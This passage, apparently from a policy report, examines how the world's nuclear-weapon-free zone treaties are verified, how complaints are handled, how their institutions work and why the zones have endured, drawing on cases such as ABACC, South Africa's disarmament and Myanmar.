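Tlatelolco's members must report to OPANAL and the IAEA every six months, but many reports have arrived late. OPANAL attributes the delays to bureaucracy rather than deliberate evasion, since a report may have to pass through a nuclear regulator, an energy ministry and a foreign ministry. In November 2018 its General Conference adopted a voluntary standard form. The responsible official enters their name, their post and the dates covered, then signs and stamps a declaration that no prohibited activity took place. OPANAL reports that more states use the form each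 year and that compliance has tangibly improved, but it gives no figures.

This short form requires no evidence and will not expose a secret programme. But a government has to check with its own agencies twice a year to complete it, and a named official would have to lie in writing to hide a programme. For a Caribbean state with no reactor, the exercise probably has little value beyond this.

The African treaty is more ambitious and requires members to report yearly on their nuclear activities. Samuel and colleagues found that these reports differ in focus and quality because AFCONE's contacts are spread across foreign ministries, regulators, science ministries and universities. AFCONE would also need more money to check the reports on the ground. Under the Rarotonga and Bangkok treaties, members have to report only significant events that affect the treaty, while the Central Asian treaty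 has no reporting system of its own.

The Central Asian treaty is the only one that requires every member to conclude an Additional Protocol. The other four opened for signature before the model text existed. The requirement suits the region because Kazakhstan is the world's largest uranium producer and ordinary safeguards do not apply to ore. Under an Additional Protocol, a state must tell the IAEA where its uranium mines are and how much they can produce. The treaty also forbids members to supply nuclear material to any non-nuclear state that lacks an Additional Protocol, which extends the requirement to buyers outside the region.

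Tlatelolco went furthest on special inspections, which are held outside the routine schedule in response to a doubt or complaint. Under the original Article 16, a member that suspected another of a violation could state its reasons, and OPANAL's Council then had to arrange an inspection immediately. The accused member could not veto it. Such strong inspection powers were highly unusual for 1967. A member under suspicion could also request an inspection to clear its name. The government that requested an inspection normally paid for it.

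The 1992 amendment to the Treaty of Tlatelolco gave the IAEA responsibility for inspecting suspected violations. A member that suspects another state must first go to the Council of OPANAL, the treaty's agency. The Council has five member states and decides by simple majority. It may authorise the secretary-general to ask the suspected state for an explanation, and it may also submit a request for an inspection "for the consideration of" the IAEA, which decides under its own agreement with the state. The IAEA must consult the government first, and it needs the government's consent to go beyond the places it usually inspects, unless the IAEA's board of governors decides that access is essential and urgent.

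The founders' automatic inspection was stronger on paper, but OPANAL never carried one out and had neither trained inspectors nor a laboratory. The IAEA has both but is reluctant to use its power to demand special inspections. It has demanded one from an unwilling state only once, in North Korea in 1993, and North Korea refused. By giving up the automatic inspection, Latin America lost a possible deterrent, but the procedure probably wouldn't have worked well in a crisis.

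### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil, two of Tlatelolco's long-standing holdouts, set up the strongest regional checks. From the 1950s each built up a nuclear industry while watching the other's. By the 1970s both had military governments and were working towards enrichment plants that inspectors could not check. There is no firm evidence that either government ever decided to build a bomb, but each had reason to fear that the other might.

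Relations between Argentina and Brazil began to improve under military rule. In 1979 the two countries and Paraguay settled a long quarrel over dams on the Paraná river, and in 1980 Argentina and Brazil signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation. In November 1983 Argentina announced that it had learned to enrich uranium at a secret plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. Its president had told his Brazilian counterpart beforehand. Brazil likewise told Argentina before announcing its own success with enrichment in 1987.

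Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil set up a joint committee on nuclear policy in 1985, and the two presidents' later visits to each other's nuclear sites served as informal inspections. Sarney toured Argentina's Pilcaniyeu facility in July 1987, and Alfonsín went to the Brazilian navy's enrichment centre at Iperó in April 1988. Each brought engineers who could judge what they saw. In September 1990 Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, publicly closed a deep shaft at Cachimbo, in the Amazon, that the Brazilian air force had apparently drilled for nuclear tests.

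The two governments formalized these habits in an agreement signed at Guadalajara, Mexico, in July 1991. It created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro. Operators keep accounts much as they do under IAEA safeguards and report through their national authorities. ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. Most of them work for nuclear bodies at home, and ABACC calls them up for particular missions, so someone who runs or regulates a plant in one country may inspect a similar one in the other.

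This makes the inspectors hard to fool, and gives the job of looking for a secret programme to the people with most to lose from one. Two friendly governments might still agree to overlook each other's violations, so the four-party agreement of December 1991, between Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA, puts both countries' nuclear material under IAEA safeguards as well. The two agencies share equipment and often inspect together to avoid duplicating work, but each must reach its own conclusion.

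The arrangement has not prevented every dispute. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its new commercial enrichment plant at Resende, saying it had to protect its technology. Brazil and the IAEA eventually agreed that inspectors could check the pipes and the flow of uranium while screens hid most of the machines. Neither Argentina nor Brazil has accepted an Additional Protocol. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export controls, agreed that for the time being a country buying enrichment or reprocessing technology could meet the requirement for a Protocol by belonging to a regional system like ABACC.

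ABACC gives Argentina and Brazil good knowledge of each other's declared nuclear plants, but it does not give inspectors the wider access to undeclared places that an Additional Protocol would. Neighbours may accept less access because they have other ways of learning about each other, while a government on another continent has only the inspectors' findings to rely on.

Brazil's planned nuclear-powered submarine will test the system. Standard safeguards agreements let a state take nuclear material out of routine inspection for a military use other than explosives, and the four-party agreement calls for "special procedures" when that use is naval propulsion. Brazil began talks with the IAEA about these procedures in 2022, and Australia needs a similar arrangement for its submarines. A state could declare uranium as submarine fuel and then use it for a bomb while inspectors cannot see it.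 Fuel sealed inside a working reactor would be difficult to misuse, so inspectors need to check it most closely before it is loaded and after it is removed.

ABACC was not part of the original plan for Latin America's zone, but OPANAL now suggests that it can count as part of the treaty's control system. In consultations with Samuel and colleagues, officials repeatedly cited ABACC as one of the region's most important ways of building confidence. *Amplifying Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Leadership*, a paper for NTI (Dean, Jaworek and Melamed, 2026), recommends that other zones work with the IAEA, ABACC and similar bodies to develop new forms of monitoring.

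The model would be hard to copy. Argentina and Brazil were roughly equal, and each had plants worth inspecting and enough engineers to inspect the other's. Few pairs of countries in the other zones are in that position. Trust between the two governments also came before the inspections, which made it harder to reverse. The governments had settled their main quarrel twelve years before they created ABACC, and civilian presidents had already been visiting the secret plants for four years.

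### Checking that South Africa had disarmed

Confirming that a country has given up its nuclear weapons is harder than monitoring one that never built any, because inspectors have to reconstruct the past weapons programme. South Africa is the only state that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given up all of them. A pilot plant at Valindaba, beside the Pelindaba research centre, produced the country's highly enriched uranium during most of the 1980s. Armscor, the state arms company, used the uranium to build six bombs and had material for a seventh.

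In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk ordered an end to South Africa's nuclear-weapons programme. Workers took the bombs apart, melted down the uranium parts and returned the metal to the civilian atomic energy corporation. Officials also destroyed most of the design documents. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and signed its safeguards agreement in September, after the bombs were gone. Its opening declaration listed the uranium but not its former use, because the rules required only an account of current stocks.

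When IAEA inspectors arrived that November, no one had officially told them there had been a bomb. The agency's member states had asked it to check that the declaration was complete, so the inspectors had to work out how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made. As in an ordinary material balance, all the uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant must leave in the product or the waste, or remain in the machinery. The inspectors went through years of operating records and compared them with the uranium in store. Their first calculations left an apparent gap, and they spent much of the next two years investigating it.

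On 24 March 1993 de Klerk told parliament about the bombs. The IAEA added nuclear weapons specialists to its team, and South Africa let the team visit almost any place it asked to see. The inspectors went to the former weapons buildings, interviewed staff and examined the records of dismantling. They also traced the uranium from the enrichment plant to Armscor and back. At the Vastrap military range in the Kalahari desert, they watched workers fill in two shafts drilled for underground tests. In September 1993 the IAEA reported that it had found no sign that the declared stock was incomplete or that any part of the weapons programme survived.

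The evidence from South Africa is convincing but not proof. Inspectors never saw an intact bomb, and an audit of old records can't exclude every small error. But South Africa's bombs used a simple design that needed roughly 55 kg of highly enriched uranium each, by outside estimates, and that much would have been far harder to hide in the accounts than a few kilograms. The government also wanted the world to believe it, whereas a reluctant government with the same records could have left inspectors in doubt for decades.

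Article 6 of Pelindaba is meant to improve on this sequence by having the IAEA and AFCONE verify the dismantling as it happens. Inspectors who saw too much would learn how to build a bomb, which is a problem because most IAEA staff come from countries that have renounced nuclear weapons. The IAEA dealt with this in South Africa partly by using specialists from states that already had nuclear weapons, and any future case would probably need the same arrangement. No member has yet had a device to declare under the article.

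### Weapons that arrive from outside

A warhead on a visiting American or Russian ship does not appear in the host country's nuclear material accounts, because it belongs to another state and its material never entered the host's nuclear industry. The accounts of every plant in a zone could therefore be correct even if a ship in harbour was carrying a nuclear weapon.

Article 12 of the Treaty of Tlatelolco requires the control system to verify that nobody carries out forbidden activities with materials or weapons "introduced from abroad", but the treaty provides no good means of doing so. A host state that has agreed not to ask what a visiting ship is carrying can sign its half-yearly report in good faith. OPANAL can demand an explanation from the host, but not from the ship's owner. The IAEA's agreement with the host does not let inspectors board a foreign warship, which international law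 protects from search even in port.

Later treaties improved checks only on land. If a complaint is serious enough, Rarotonga provides for a team of three special inspectors with full access to places in the accused member's territory, and Bangkok provides for three inspectors from the IAEA. Such a team might get into a suspicious bunker or hangar, but at a foreign base it would probably also need the cooperation of the visiting forces, which none of the protocols obliges a nuclear power to give.

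The obstacle to checking ships for nuclear weapons is more legal than technical. In July 1989, American and Soviet scientists tested radiation detectors on the *Slava*, a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea with a nuclear warhead aboard. An American detector placed on the missile's launch tube identified the warhead by its gamma rays, and a Soviet helicopter picked up its neutrons from tens of metres away. Shielding and distance can defeat such instruments, so inspectors could not use them to rule out nuclear weapons across a whole fleet at sea. With the owner's permission, however, inspectors could probably determine in an afternoon whether a ship at a pier was carrying any.

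New Zealand has a partial substitute for asking other countries whether their ships carry nuclear weapons. Under its 1987 law, the prime minister may admit a foreign warship only if satisfied that it carries no nuclear explosives, and can judge this from public knowledge and intelligence about the type of ship. The government had already turned away an American destroyer, the *Buchanan*, in 1985, because the ship could carry nuclear weapons and the United States would not say whether it did. The United States then suspended its defence obligations to New Zealand. No American warship visited again until November 2016, when the prime minister decided that the destroyer *Sampson* met the law's condition.

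## Complaints, breaches and the bodies that run the treaties

Four of the five zone treaties set out a procedure for a member that suspects another of breaking the rules. The fifth, the Central Asian treaty, provides only for meetings. A complaint can end in a formal finding of breach and a report to a higher political body, but none of the five treaties has its own sanctions.

### A complaint in Latin America

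Suppose a member of the Treaty of Tlatelolco suspects that a neighbour is hiding enriched uranium. Under Article 15, three of the five members of OPANAL's Council must vote in favour before the secretary-general can ask the neighbour for an explanation. Every treaty member then learns of the question and the answer. The secretary-general cannot open a case alone, and neither can a journalist or a campaign group, even with good evidence.

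The treaty does not require a Council member to stand aside when it is under suspicion. Argentina, for example, mentioned its seat on the Council in the views it sent to the United Nations in 2025, and the treaty's wording would have allowed it to vote on whether Argentina itself should be questioned.

If the Council then requests a special inspection and the IAEA agrees to one, the Council sends the findings to all members, but it cannot declare a breach. Only the General Conference can do that, with each of the 33 members having one vote. The Conference normally meets every two years, but it can hold a special session if the Council thinks one is needed.

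Under Article 21, the Conference draws a member's attention to its failure to comply and makes recommendations. If it believes that a violation might endanger peace and security, it must report at the same time to the UN Security Council, the UN General Assembly and the Organization of American States. It also informs the IAEA.

The majority needed for such a decision is not entirely clear. In the amended text that OPANAL publishes, the voting article requires a two-thirds majority for measures under "Article 20". That was the article on violations until the 1992 amendments renumbered it as Article 21, and Article 20 now covers relations with other organisations. The drafters surely meant to keep the two-thirds rule, but if the Conference voted 18 to 15 to find a member in violation, the two sides could dispute whether the motion had passed.

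### Africa's timetable

Annex IV of the African treaty, as printed in the Centre for International Law's *African Nuclear Weapon Free Zone Treaty* (1996), sets deadlines for handling complaints. A member must first take its complaint to the government it suspects, which has thirty days to explain itself and resolve the matter. The two governments may agree on technical visits. If they don't resolve the matter, the complainant can go to AFCONE, the treaty's commission, which gives the accused government another forty-five days.

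AFCONE then decides whether the complaint has enough substance to justify an inspection. If so, it may ask the IAEA to inspect as soon as possible and may send its own representatives with the inspectors. The accused state must give the inspectors full and free access to any place or information they consider relevant. The IAEA reports its findings to AFCONE, which decides whether there has been a breach and informs all members.

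After a finding of breach, the members meet in extraordinary session. They can make recommendations to the offender and to the Organisation of African Unity, which may take the case to the Security Council. The African Union replaced that organisation in 2002 and would now take on this role. A case must therefore pass through three African bodies before it reaches the Security Council, whereas OPANAL's Conference reports to the Council directly.

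If a government complained on 1 March and everyone used all the time allowed, AFCONE could not ask for an inspection before 15 May. A state that already held highly enriched uranium metal could turn it into bomb parts long before then. The timetable suits slower problems, such as a suspicious building or an unexplained purchase, where a hasty accusation could do more harm than a delay.

The treaty sets a voting rule only for AFCONE's first meeting, where the commission was to decide by consensus if possible and otherwise by two-thirds of its members, or eight of twelve. The commission's own rules govern later votes. AFCONE pays for inspections from its budget but can charge a complainant that abuses the procedure.

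### How the Pacific and Southeast Asia differ

The Pacific treaty gives these decisions to a Consultative Committee on which every member sits. The committee decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority of those voting. Since half the members make a quorum, five of the fourteen governments could order an inspection if only seven attended. The text in the Centre for International Law's *South Pacific Nuclear Free Zone Treaty* (1985) requires the complainant to submit its evidence and bars citizens of both the complainant and the accused country from the inspection team. The Australian Government's *South Pacific Nuclear Free Zone Treaty Act 1986* provides for inspections that follow a complaint against Australia.

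Under the Southeast Asian treaty, any member can ask another to clarify an ambiguous situation, either directly or through an Executive Committee of senior officials. Requesting a fact-finding mission is a separate step, and the member must specify its doubts, the location and the clause at issue. The committee has three weeks to reject the request if it is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The two governments in the dispute take no part in that decision, a sensible rule that the other treaties lack.

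| | Tlatelolco | Rarotonga | Bangkok | Pelindaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who considers an inspection | Council of five | Committee of all members | Committee of all members except the two in dispute | Commission of twelve |
| Deadlines | None | None, only a "reasonable opportunity" to explain | Three weeks to screen the request, three more to send the mission | 30 days, then 45 days |
| Who inspects | IAEA, if it agrees | Three inspectors whom the committee appoints | Three IAEA inspectors | IAEA, at the commission's request |
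| Who finds a breach | General Conference | Consultative Committee | Executive Committee | Commission |
| Last resort in the treaty | UN, Organization of American States and IAEA | Members' meeting at the Pacific Islands Forum | Foreign ministers, who may go to the IAEA and the UN | African Union, which may go to the Security Council |

Members of the Central Asian zone review compliance at yearly consultative meetings, and any of them can ask for an extraordinary meeting. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Central Asia Nuclear Weapon Free Zone* notes that these reviews have no direct link to IAEA safeguards. A government with doubts about compliance can raise them with its neighbours or, separately, with the IAEA.

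These procedures are mainly for complaints against fellow members. Tlatelolco and Rarotonga have none for a nuclear power that breaks its promises under a protocol. Bangkok provides for a special meeting in that case, but no nuclear power has signed its protocol. The African treaty's annex covers some outside states, but the Centre for International Law's unofficial copy refers to parties to Protocol II, on nuclear testing, in one paragraph and Protocol III, on overseas territories, in another. Protocol III, whose only party is France, makes more sense in both places because its parties accept the treaty's own obligations and could have inspectors on their territory.

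### What happens to a state that breaks the rules

None of the treaties lets members fine an offender, expel it or cut off its trade. Members can recommend that it comply, publicise its failure and refer the matter to a more powerful body. The ASEAN treaty has the broadest wording. If an offender does not put things right within a reasonable time, the foreign ministers may decide on "any measure" they consider appropriate, but only by consensus or a two-thirds vote.

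Any real penalty would have to come from another organisation. The Security Council can impose sanctions, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them. The IAEA can withdraw technical assistance. The African Union's founding charter allows political and economic sanctions against a member that ignores the Union's decisions. A referral to the Union could therefore have some force, but Pelindaba does not oblige the Union to act.

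Cases can also reach the Security Council without first going through the zone's procedure. Any UN member can bring a dangerous dispute to the Council under the UN Charter, and the IAEA's board can report a safeguards breach to it. The board reported Libya's case in March 2004, three months after Libya admitted its secret weapons programme, but for information only because Libya was cooperating. AFCONE could not have taken part because the African treaty was not yet in force.

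### An untested procedure, and the case of Myanmar

It is not clear whether any member of a zone has ever taken a formal complaint to a decision. OPANAL's 2025 account of its own history mentions no such case, and neither does the zone-by-zone review by Samuel and colleagues. A finding serious enough to go to the UN would probably have left a public record, but a complaint that two governments settled between themselves in the first thirty days might not have.

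The closest thing to a test came in Southeast Asia. In June 2010 the Democratic Voice of Burma, an exile broadcaster, published documents and photographs from Sai Thein Win, a former army officer, who said that Myanmar's military government was trying to build nuclear weapons. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector who examined the material for the broadcaster, concluded that the equipment made sense only for a weapons programme. He also thought that the workmanship was poor and the project was a long way from success.

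This seems to be the kind of case ASEAN's negotiators wrote the fact-finding procedure for. Myanmar was a member of the zone, the allegation concerned particular sites, and the IAEA had little access of its own because Myanmar still had the old small quantities protocol. Yet there is no public sign that any ASEAN government requested a mission. The IAEA asked Myanmar for information, and Myanmar denied the allegations. In November 2012, as it was opening up politically and President Obama was about to visit, Myanmar said it would accept an IAEA Additional Protocol, which it signed in September 2013.

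The people Samuel and colleagues consulted said the Myanmar episode was the only one that had tested the region's non-nuclear norm, and they still judged the treaty effective. Myanmar did not get a bomb, but the treaty's complaint procedure played no visible part in that. ASEAN governments are reluctant to interfere in each other's affairs, and requesting a mission would have meant publicly doubting a fellow member's word. The procedure may still have had some value as a threat, though nobody can show that it did.

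### Four ways to run a zone

OPANAL is a standing agency that dates from 1969. It has a Conference, a Council and a permanent secretariat in Mexico City. The secretary-general serves a four-year term and can be re-elected once. The secretary-general cannot be Mexican, which stops the host country from running the agency as its own.

In a normal year the secretariat collects the members' half-yearly declarations. ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine inspection agency, supplies them for both countries, according to Brazil's submission to the UN. OPANAL's members also agree on joint positions for disarmament conferences, and they drafted the resolution that led to the new UN study of the zones. Much of the remaining work is teaching, which the treaty does not mention. OPANAL says it has run twelve editions of its disarmament course since 2017 and has had sixty interns in two programmes, including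 twenty-four from Mexico.

The agency is probably most useful because it lets governments raise a worry before it becomes a complaint. Officials told Samuel and colleagues that any member can do so at a regular meeting, and that urgent matters can be raised quickly. Its weaknesses are late declarations and a shortage of money. OPANAL says that budget limits restrict its work, though it gives no figures, and that it still has no permanent headquarters after more than half a century. It also wants to pay salaries closer to those of other international bodies to attract qualified staff.

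AFCONE has a wider mandate than OPANAL and less capacity to carry it out. Besides checking compliance, it is supposed to promote nuclear science for medicine, farming and industry. The United Nations' *Treaty of Pelindaba* describes it as the African Union's specialised agency for nuclear activities, with headquarters in Pretoria. Its twelve member states serve three-year terms, and the treaty requires some of them to have advanced nuclear programmes.

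AFCONE started slowly. The treaty took effect in July 2009, and the commission held its first ordinary session in Addis Ababa on 5 May 2011, according to a paper the United Nations circulated in 2015. At that session, it still had to discuss the rules of procedure, the budget and how much each member should pay. It had no secretariat until 2015. Several people Samuel and colleagues consulted said that systematic collection of information began only in 2022.

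VERTIC's *Verifying the African Nuclear Weapon Free Zone* (2019) records that, by 2019, twelve of the treaty's about forty parties had submitted annual reports and seventeen had named a national contact point. Every party owed a report each year. AFCONE is also short of staff, and many of its member governments have only a limited understanding of what it is for. A government that doesn't know what AFCONE does is unlikely to bring it a complaint. The treaty allows the commission to create its own inspection system, but the commission struggles to collect reports, so this seems a distant prospect.

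The Pacific and Southeast Asian zones each rely on a regional organisation that their governments had already set up for other purposes. In the Pacific, the head of the Forum Secretariat circulates members' reports and gives the Forum an annual account of the treaty. The treaty's Consultative Committee meets when a member asks. Using the Forum costs little and puts nuclear questions before leaders who are already meeting about fishing, climate and security. But people in the region told Samuel and colleagues that the treaty gets little political attention between meetings. Members have recently been updating the committee's procedures, which the same people considered more realistic than creating a new agency.

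ASEAN's foreign ministers make up the Bangkok treaty's commission, which usually meets during their annual gathering. According to ASEAN, it first met in Singapore on 24 July 1999, two years after the treaty took effect, and assigned the Executive Committee its tasks. The ministers now review the treaty each year and adopt successive plans of action on safeguards, nuclear security and safety, which take the work well beyond the original bans. The commission lacks continuity because its chair changes every year. This has slowed the talks with the nuclear powers and would also be a problem in a long dispute over compliance.

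The Central Asian zone has no treaty body. Its five member governments take turns hosting consultative meetings, and the rules of procedure for these meetings accompany the Centre for International Law's *Treaty on a Nuclear Weapon Free Zone in Central Asia* (2006). The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Assumes Chairmanship in the Central Asian Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone* (2026) describes a meeting at which Kazakhstan took over the chair for the year. The members discussed their joint work in 2025 and their plans for 2026, including closer coordination at the UN.

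Kazakhstan has at times favoured a small coordination unit, but the other members worry about the cost and about how it would fit with Kyrgyzstan's role as keeper of the treaty's records. The members have had difficulty finding and checking documents they have already signed. This could matter a great deal in a dispute, when they would need to establish which text everyone had agreed to. The arrangement works because the five members agree on the zone's purpose and the IAEA carries out inspections under strong safeguards. It would probably work badly if two members disagreed over compliance.

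### What officials said the zones need

Samuel and colleagues work for Open Nuclear Network, a programme of the PAX sapiens foundation. Between November 2025 and March 2026 they consulted officials from every zone, members of the UN's expert group, diplomats, UN staff and independent experts. They concluded that no single type of institution suits every region, but that every zone needs at least five things:

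1. a recognised focal point, whether an agency, a regional organisation or a regular meeting with enough authority;
2. routine meetings where members can review the treaty and raise concerns early;
3. a way to preserve records and knowledge when staff and governments change;
4. some capacity to deal with outside states, especially those that have not joined the protocols;
5. a link between the treaty and the practical work of safeguards and peaceful nuclear energy.

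OPANAL comes closest to meeting all five. AFCONE is weakest on the fourth, as the lack of a procedure for Diego Garcia shows, and Central Asia is weakest on the third. The list describes what an institution needs to be useful, but a zone can survive with less. Central Asia has kept its zone since 2009 without a permanent focal point or a reliable archive.

The list also omits any ability to investigate complaints or rule on them. The second requirement comes closest, but it covers worries that members can still settle by talking. The omission fits the zones' experience, in which governments have relied on conversation and the IAEA. It may also reflect who answered the questions, since officials who run a friendly regional body have little reason to dwell on what it would do if a member cheated.

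Samuel and colleagues also do not say how many people they consulted, and their notes identify the consultations by date but not by name, so a reader cannot tell whether a statement about Africa comes from one official or ten. People who work for an institution tend to think that it matters and needs more money, and Samuel used to represent AFCONE. The criticisms are more credible than the praise, because officials are usually reluctant to admit that their own members do not know what their commission does, although such an admission can also support a request for a larger budget.

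Dean and colleagues reached similar conclusions in a separate series of consultations for NTI. They found that most zones lack robust structures for running their treaties, and recommended secretariats where none exist. Their workshops included representatives of OPANAL and AFCONE, so the two projects probably heard some of the same views, which weakens the confirmation.

Dean and colleagues also suggest that each zone test its readiness with simulated crises. The zones could start with a mock complaint, which would cost little. In a few days, officials could find out whether AFCONE can pay for an inspection, whether five Pacific governments would really vote for one, and what ASEAN would do if a member refused to let the inspectors in.

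## Why the zones have lasted

The zones have lasted mainly because they require little of governments that had already decided against nuclear weapons. Several members once wanted a bomb or seriously considered one, but all of them had dropped the idea before a zone treaty bound them. The treaties may also make it harder for a later government to change course, though no member has yet seriously tested this.

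### The record

A treaty's durability can be judged by whether members have left, whether any have acquired or hosted nuclear weapons, whether membership has grown, and whether the treaty has survived events that might have broken it.

No member has ever withdrawn from a zone, but withdrawals from the NPT are also rare. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts one departure, North Korea's, among more than 190 members. Adding up every member's years in its treaty gives roughly 9,000 for the NPT and 3,000 for the zones. At the NPT's rate, we would expect about a third of one withdrawal from the zones by now, so the absence of any is little evidence of whether they hold their members better.

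No state is known to have acquired a nuclear weapon after a zone treaty took effect for it. Nobody has shown that a member let a foreign power base nuclear weapons on its soil either, but this is harder to check because foreign powers do not say what their visiting ships and aircraft carry.

Membership has grown from Mexico alone in late 1967 to 105 states. It cannot grow much further, because each treaty is open only to states in its own region. Every Latin American state had joined by 2002. In the Pacific, Samuel and colleagues report continuing interest in bringing in Palau and the Federated States of Micronesia. Ten African signatories have yet to ratify their treaty. No new zone has been added since 2006.

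The treaties have also survived armed conflict. Members have fought each other, as Peru and Ecuador did in 1995, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan in 2022, and Thailand and Cambodia in 2025, without either side leaving its zone. Nuclear powers have attacked members with conventional weapons. The United States invaded Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989, and in 2011 American, British and French aircraft helped overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in Libya, eight years after he gave up his nuclear programme. Many commentators took Libya as proof that disarming is dangerous, yet no African government left the zone over it. The evidence from these three countries is limited, because the governments that took over owed their position partly to the attackers and had little reason to seek a deterrent against them.

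### Members that had already given up the bomb

One explanation for this record is that only states that did not want nuclear weapons joined the zones. If so, the zones would look successful even if the treaties had no effect.

*Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment* (Fuhrmann and Li, 2008) examined which states join nuclear-weapon-free zones. It covered all 109 states then eligible for a zone and used event history analysis, which estimates how a state's circumstances change its chance of ratifying in any given year. Military conflicts, which might lead a state to want a bomb, and nuclear-related resources, which might help it build one, made ratification less likely. States that expected future conflict with the nuclear powers were more likely to ratify. The study found only limited support for the idea that states join for the sake of norms or reputation.

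These results support the selection argument, though not in its simplest form. States with the best reasons and means to build a bomb tended to stay out or join late, but some of those that joined were concerned about nuclear danger and apparently wanted protection from the nuclear powers. The study covers only ratification, not how states behaved once they were members.

*Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* (2024) similarly found that, for disarmament agreements in general between 1976 and 2020, states with active rivals took longer to ratify. Demanding obligations also slowed ratification, while precise wording and delegating tasks to an outside body sped it up. The zone treaties have demanding obligations but delegate most of the checking to the IAEA, so these two effects would work against each other.

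Selection explains most of the membership. Saint Lucia and Tonga were never going to build a bomb. But every zone includes at least one country for which the question was once real:

- Argentina and Brazil built enrichment plants outside international inspection.
- Australian governments considered a bomb in the 1950s and 1960s, before Australia ratified the NPT in 1973.
- Indonesian officials announced in 1964 and 1965, under President Sukarno, that the country would soon have a bomb. His successor, Suharto, dropped the idea.
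- South Africa built six bombs, and Libya bought equipment to make its own.
- Kazakhstan inherited more than a thousand Soviet warheads and had sent the last of them to Russia by 1995.

All seven had changed course before a zone treaty bound them. Pelindaba could not have caused South Africa's decision, since President de Klerk ordered the bombs dismantled six years before the treaty opened for signature. Argentina and Brazil agreed to inspect each other's nuclear facilities three years before they joined Tlatelolco.

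Libya is the hardest case for the view that these treaties restrain governments. It had been in the NPT since 1975, and signing Pelindaba did not stop it from starting to buy centrifuges about a year later. In the zone's defence, the treaty was not yet in force, and Libya ratified it in 2005, after giving up its nuclear weapons programme.

Mendenhall (2020), in *Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zones and Contemporary Arms Control*, argues that the main obstacle to the spread of nuclear weapons is now a lack of motive rather than means, because many more states could build a bomb than have done so. On her account, a zone cannot physically stop a member from building one, but it makes doing so more damaging to the state's reputation and helps neighbours notice.

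NTI answers the selection argument differently, saying that many members face serious threats in their regions and have still concluded that they are safer without nuclear weapons. This is true of Argentina and Brazil, which gave up real options to build them, but their example doesn't show that the zone led them to that conclusion.

### What the NPT had already done

Every member of the Southeast Asian and Central Asian zones, and nearly every member of the African and South Pacific zones, was already in the NPT when its zone's treaty took effect. These states had therefore made a global commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons before they made a regional one. Finaud (2014) noted that most observers considered Mongolia's nuclear-weapon-free status redundant for this reason.

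Tlatelolco is the exception. It bound its first members before the NPT existed, and it bound Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Cuba before they joined the NPT. Of these four, only Argentina and Brazil had the plants to make bomb material. Tlatelolco bound Argentina for about thirteen months before the NPT did, and Brazil for a little over four years. Neither made a bomb in that time, but both were already under IAEA safeguards through their joint agreement with ABACC, the agency through which they inspect each other. The zone treaty has therefore never been tested as the only restraint on a state able to make a weapon.

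It is unclear how much the NPT itself achieves. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews thirteen quantitative studies. Six found that NPT members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Weapons programmes are secret, so researchers have to judge when each one began, and there are so few that a different start date for one can change a study's result.

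Selection is a more basic problem. Some governments join the NPT because they never wanted a bomb. Others join under pressure and then find that inspections make it impossible to build one. Still others may inherit membership and regret it, but stay because the consequences of leaving would be too severe. The treaty restrains only the last two groups, but all three look the same in the data because even a government that wants a bomb has a strong reason to claim that it doesn't.

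The most careful attempt to get round this that the CSIS article describes is Fuhrmann and Lupu's 2016 study. They estimated how likely each state was to ratify the NPT, then compared members with otherwise similar non-members. They put the probability that a state was pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year at 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it. According to the article, this is strong evidence of a large effect, provided Fuhrmann and Lupu did not miss an important difference between the states. That is hard to rule out because governments hide their nuclear ambitions.

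If the lower rate of 1.14 per cent a year applied to the zones, their 3,000 combined years of membership should have included about 34 in which a member was pursuing a bomb. The known total is zero, although exiles accused Myanmar of pursuing one around 2010. Such figures can settle little, because the zones may prevent what the NPT does not, or a typical zone member may be far less interested in nuclear weapons than the states in Fuhrmann and Lupu's comparison. The second explanation is much more plausible for most of the Caribbean and the Pacific.

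A better test of whether the regional promise restrains zone members on its own would be how they behaved if the NPT weakened, for example because more states left it, while the zones stayed in place. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) describes continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses after the 2026 NPT review conference.

### Changes of government

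Political change made several of the zones possible. New Zealand's Labour government proposed a South Pacific zone in 1975, but conservative parties won the elections in both Australia and New Zealand later that year and dropped the plan. Australia's Labor government revived it after winning power in 1983, and the treaty was ready two years later. The Philippine Senate, restored after the fall of Ferdinand Marcos, voted in 1991 to end the American bases, which removed the main obstacle to a zone in Southeast Asia. The African treaty came soon after the end of apartheid, and the Central Asian treaty came after the region's states gained independence from the Soviet Union.

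Lacovsky, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, compared all five zones with the Middle East in *Nuclear Weapons Free Zones: A Comparative Perspective* (2021). He concluded that a zone did not require democracy, although democratisation could help to overcome the resistance of hesitant governments. Consistent with this, Argentina, Brazil and Chile had all returned to civilian rule before they joined. But relations between Argentina and Brazil had begun to improve under military rule.

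The governments of Central Asia were authoritarian when they signed their zone's treaty, and most still are. Elsewhere, soldiers have overthrown elected governments but kept their countries in the treaty. Military governments in Mali and Burkina Faso took their countries out of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, in January 2025 but stayed in Pelindaba. Nicaragua left the Organization of American States in 2023 and remains a member of Tlatelolco. Burundi and the Philippines left the International Criminal Court but stayed in their zones.

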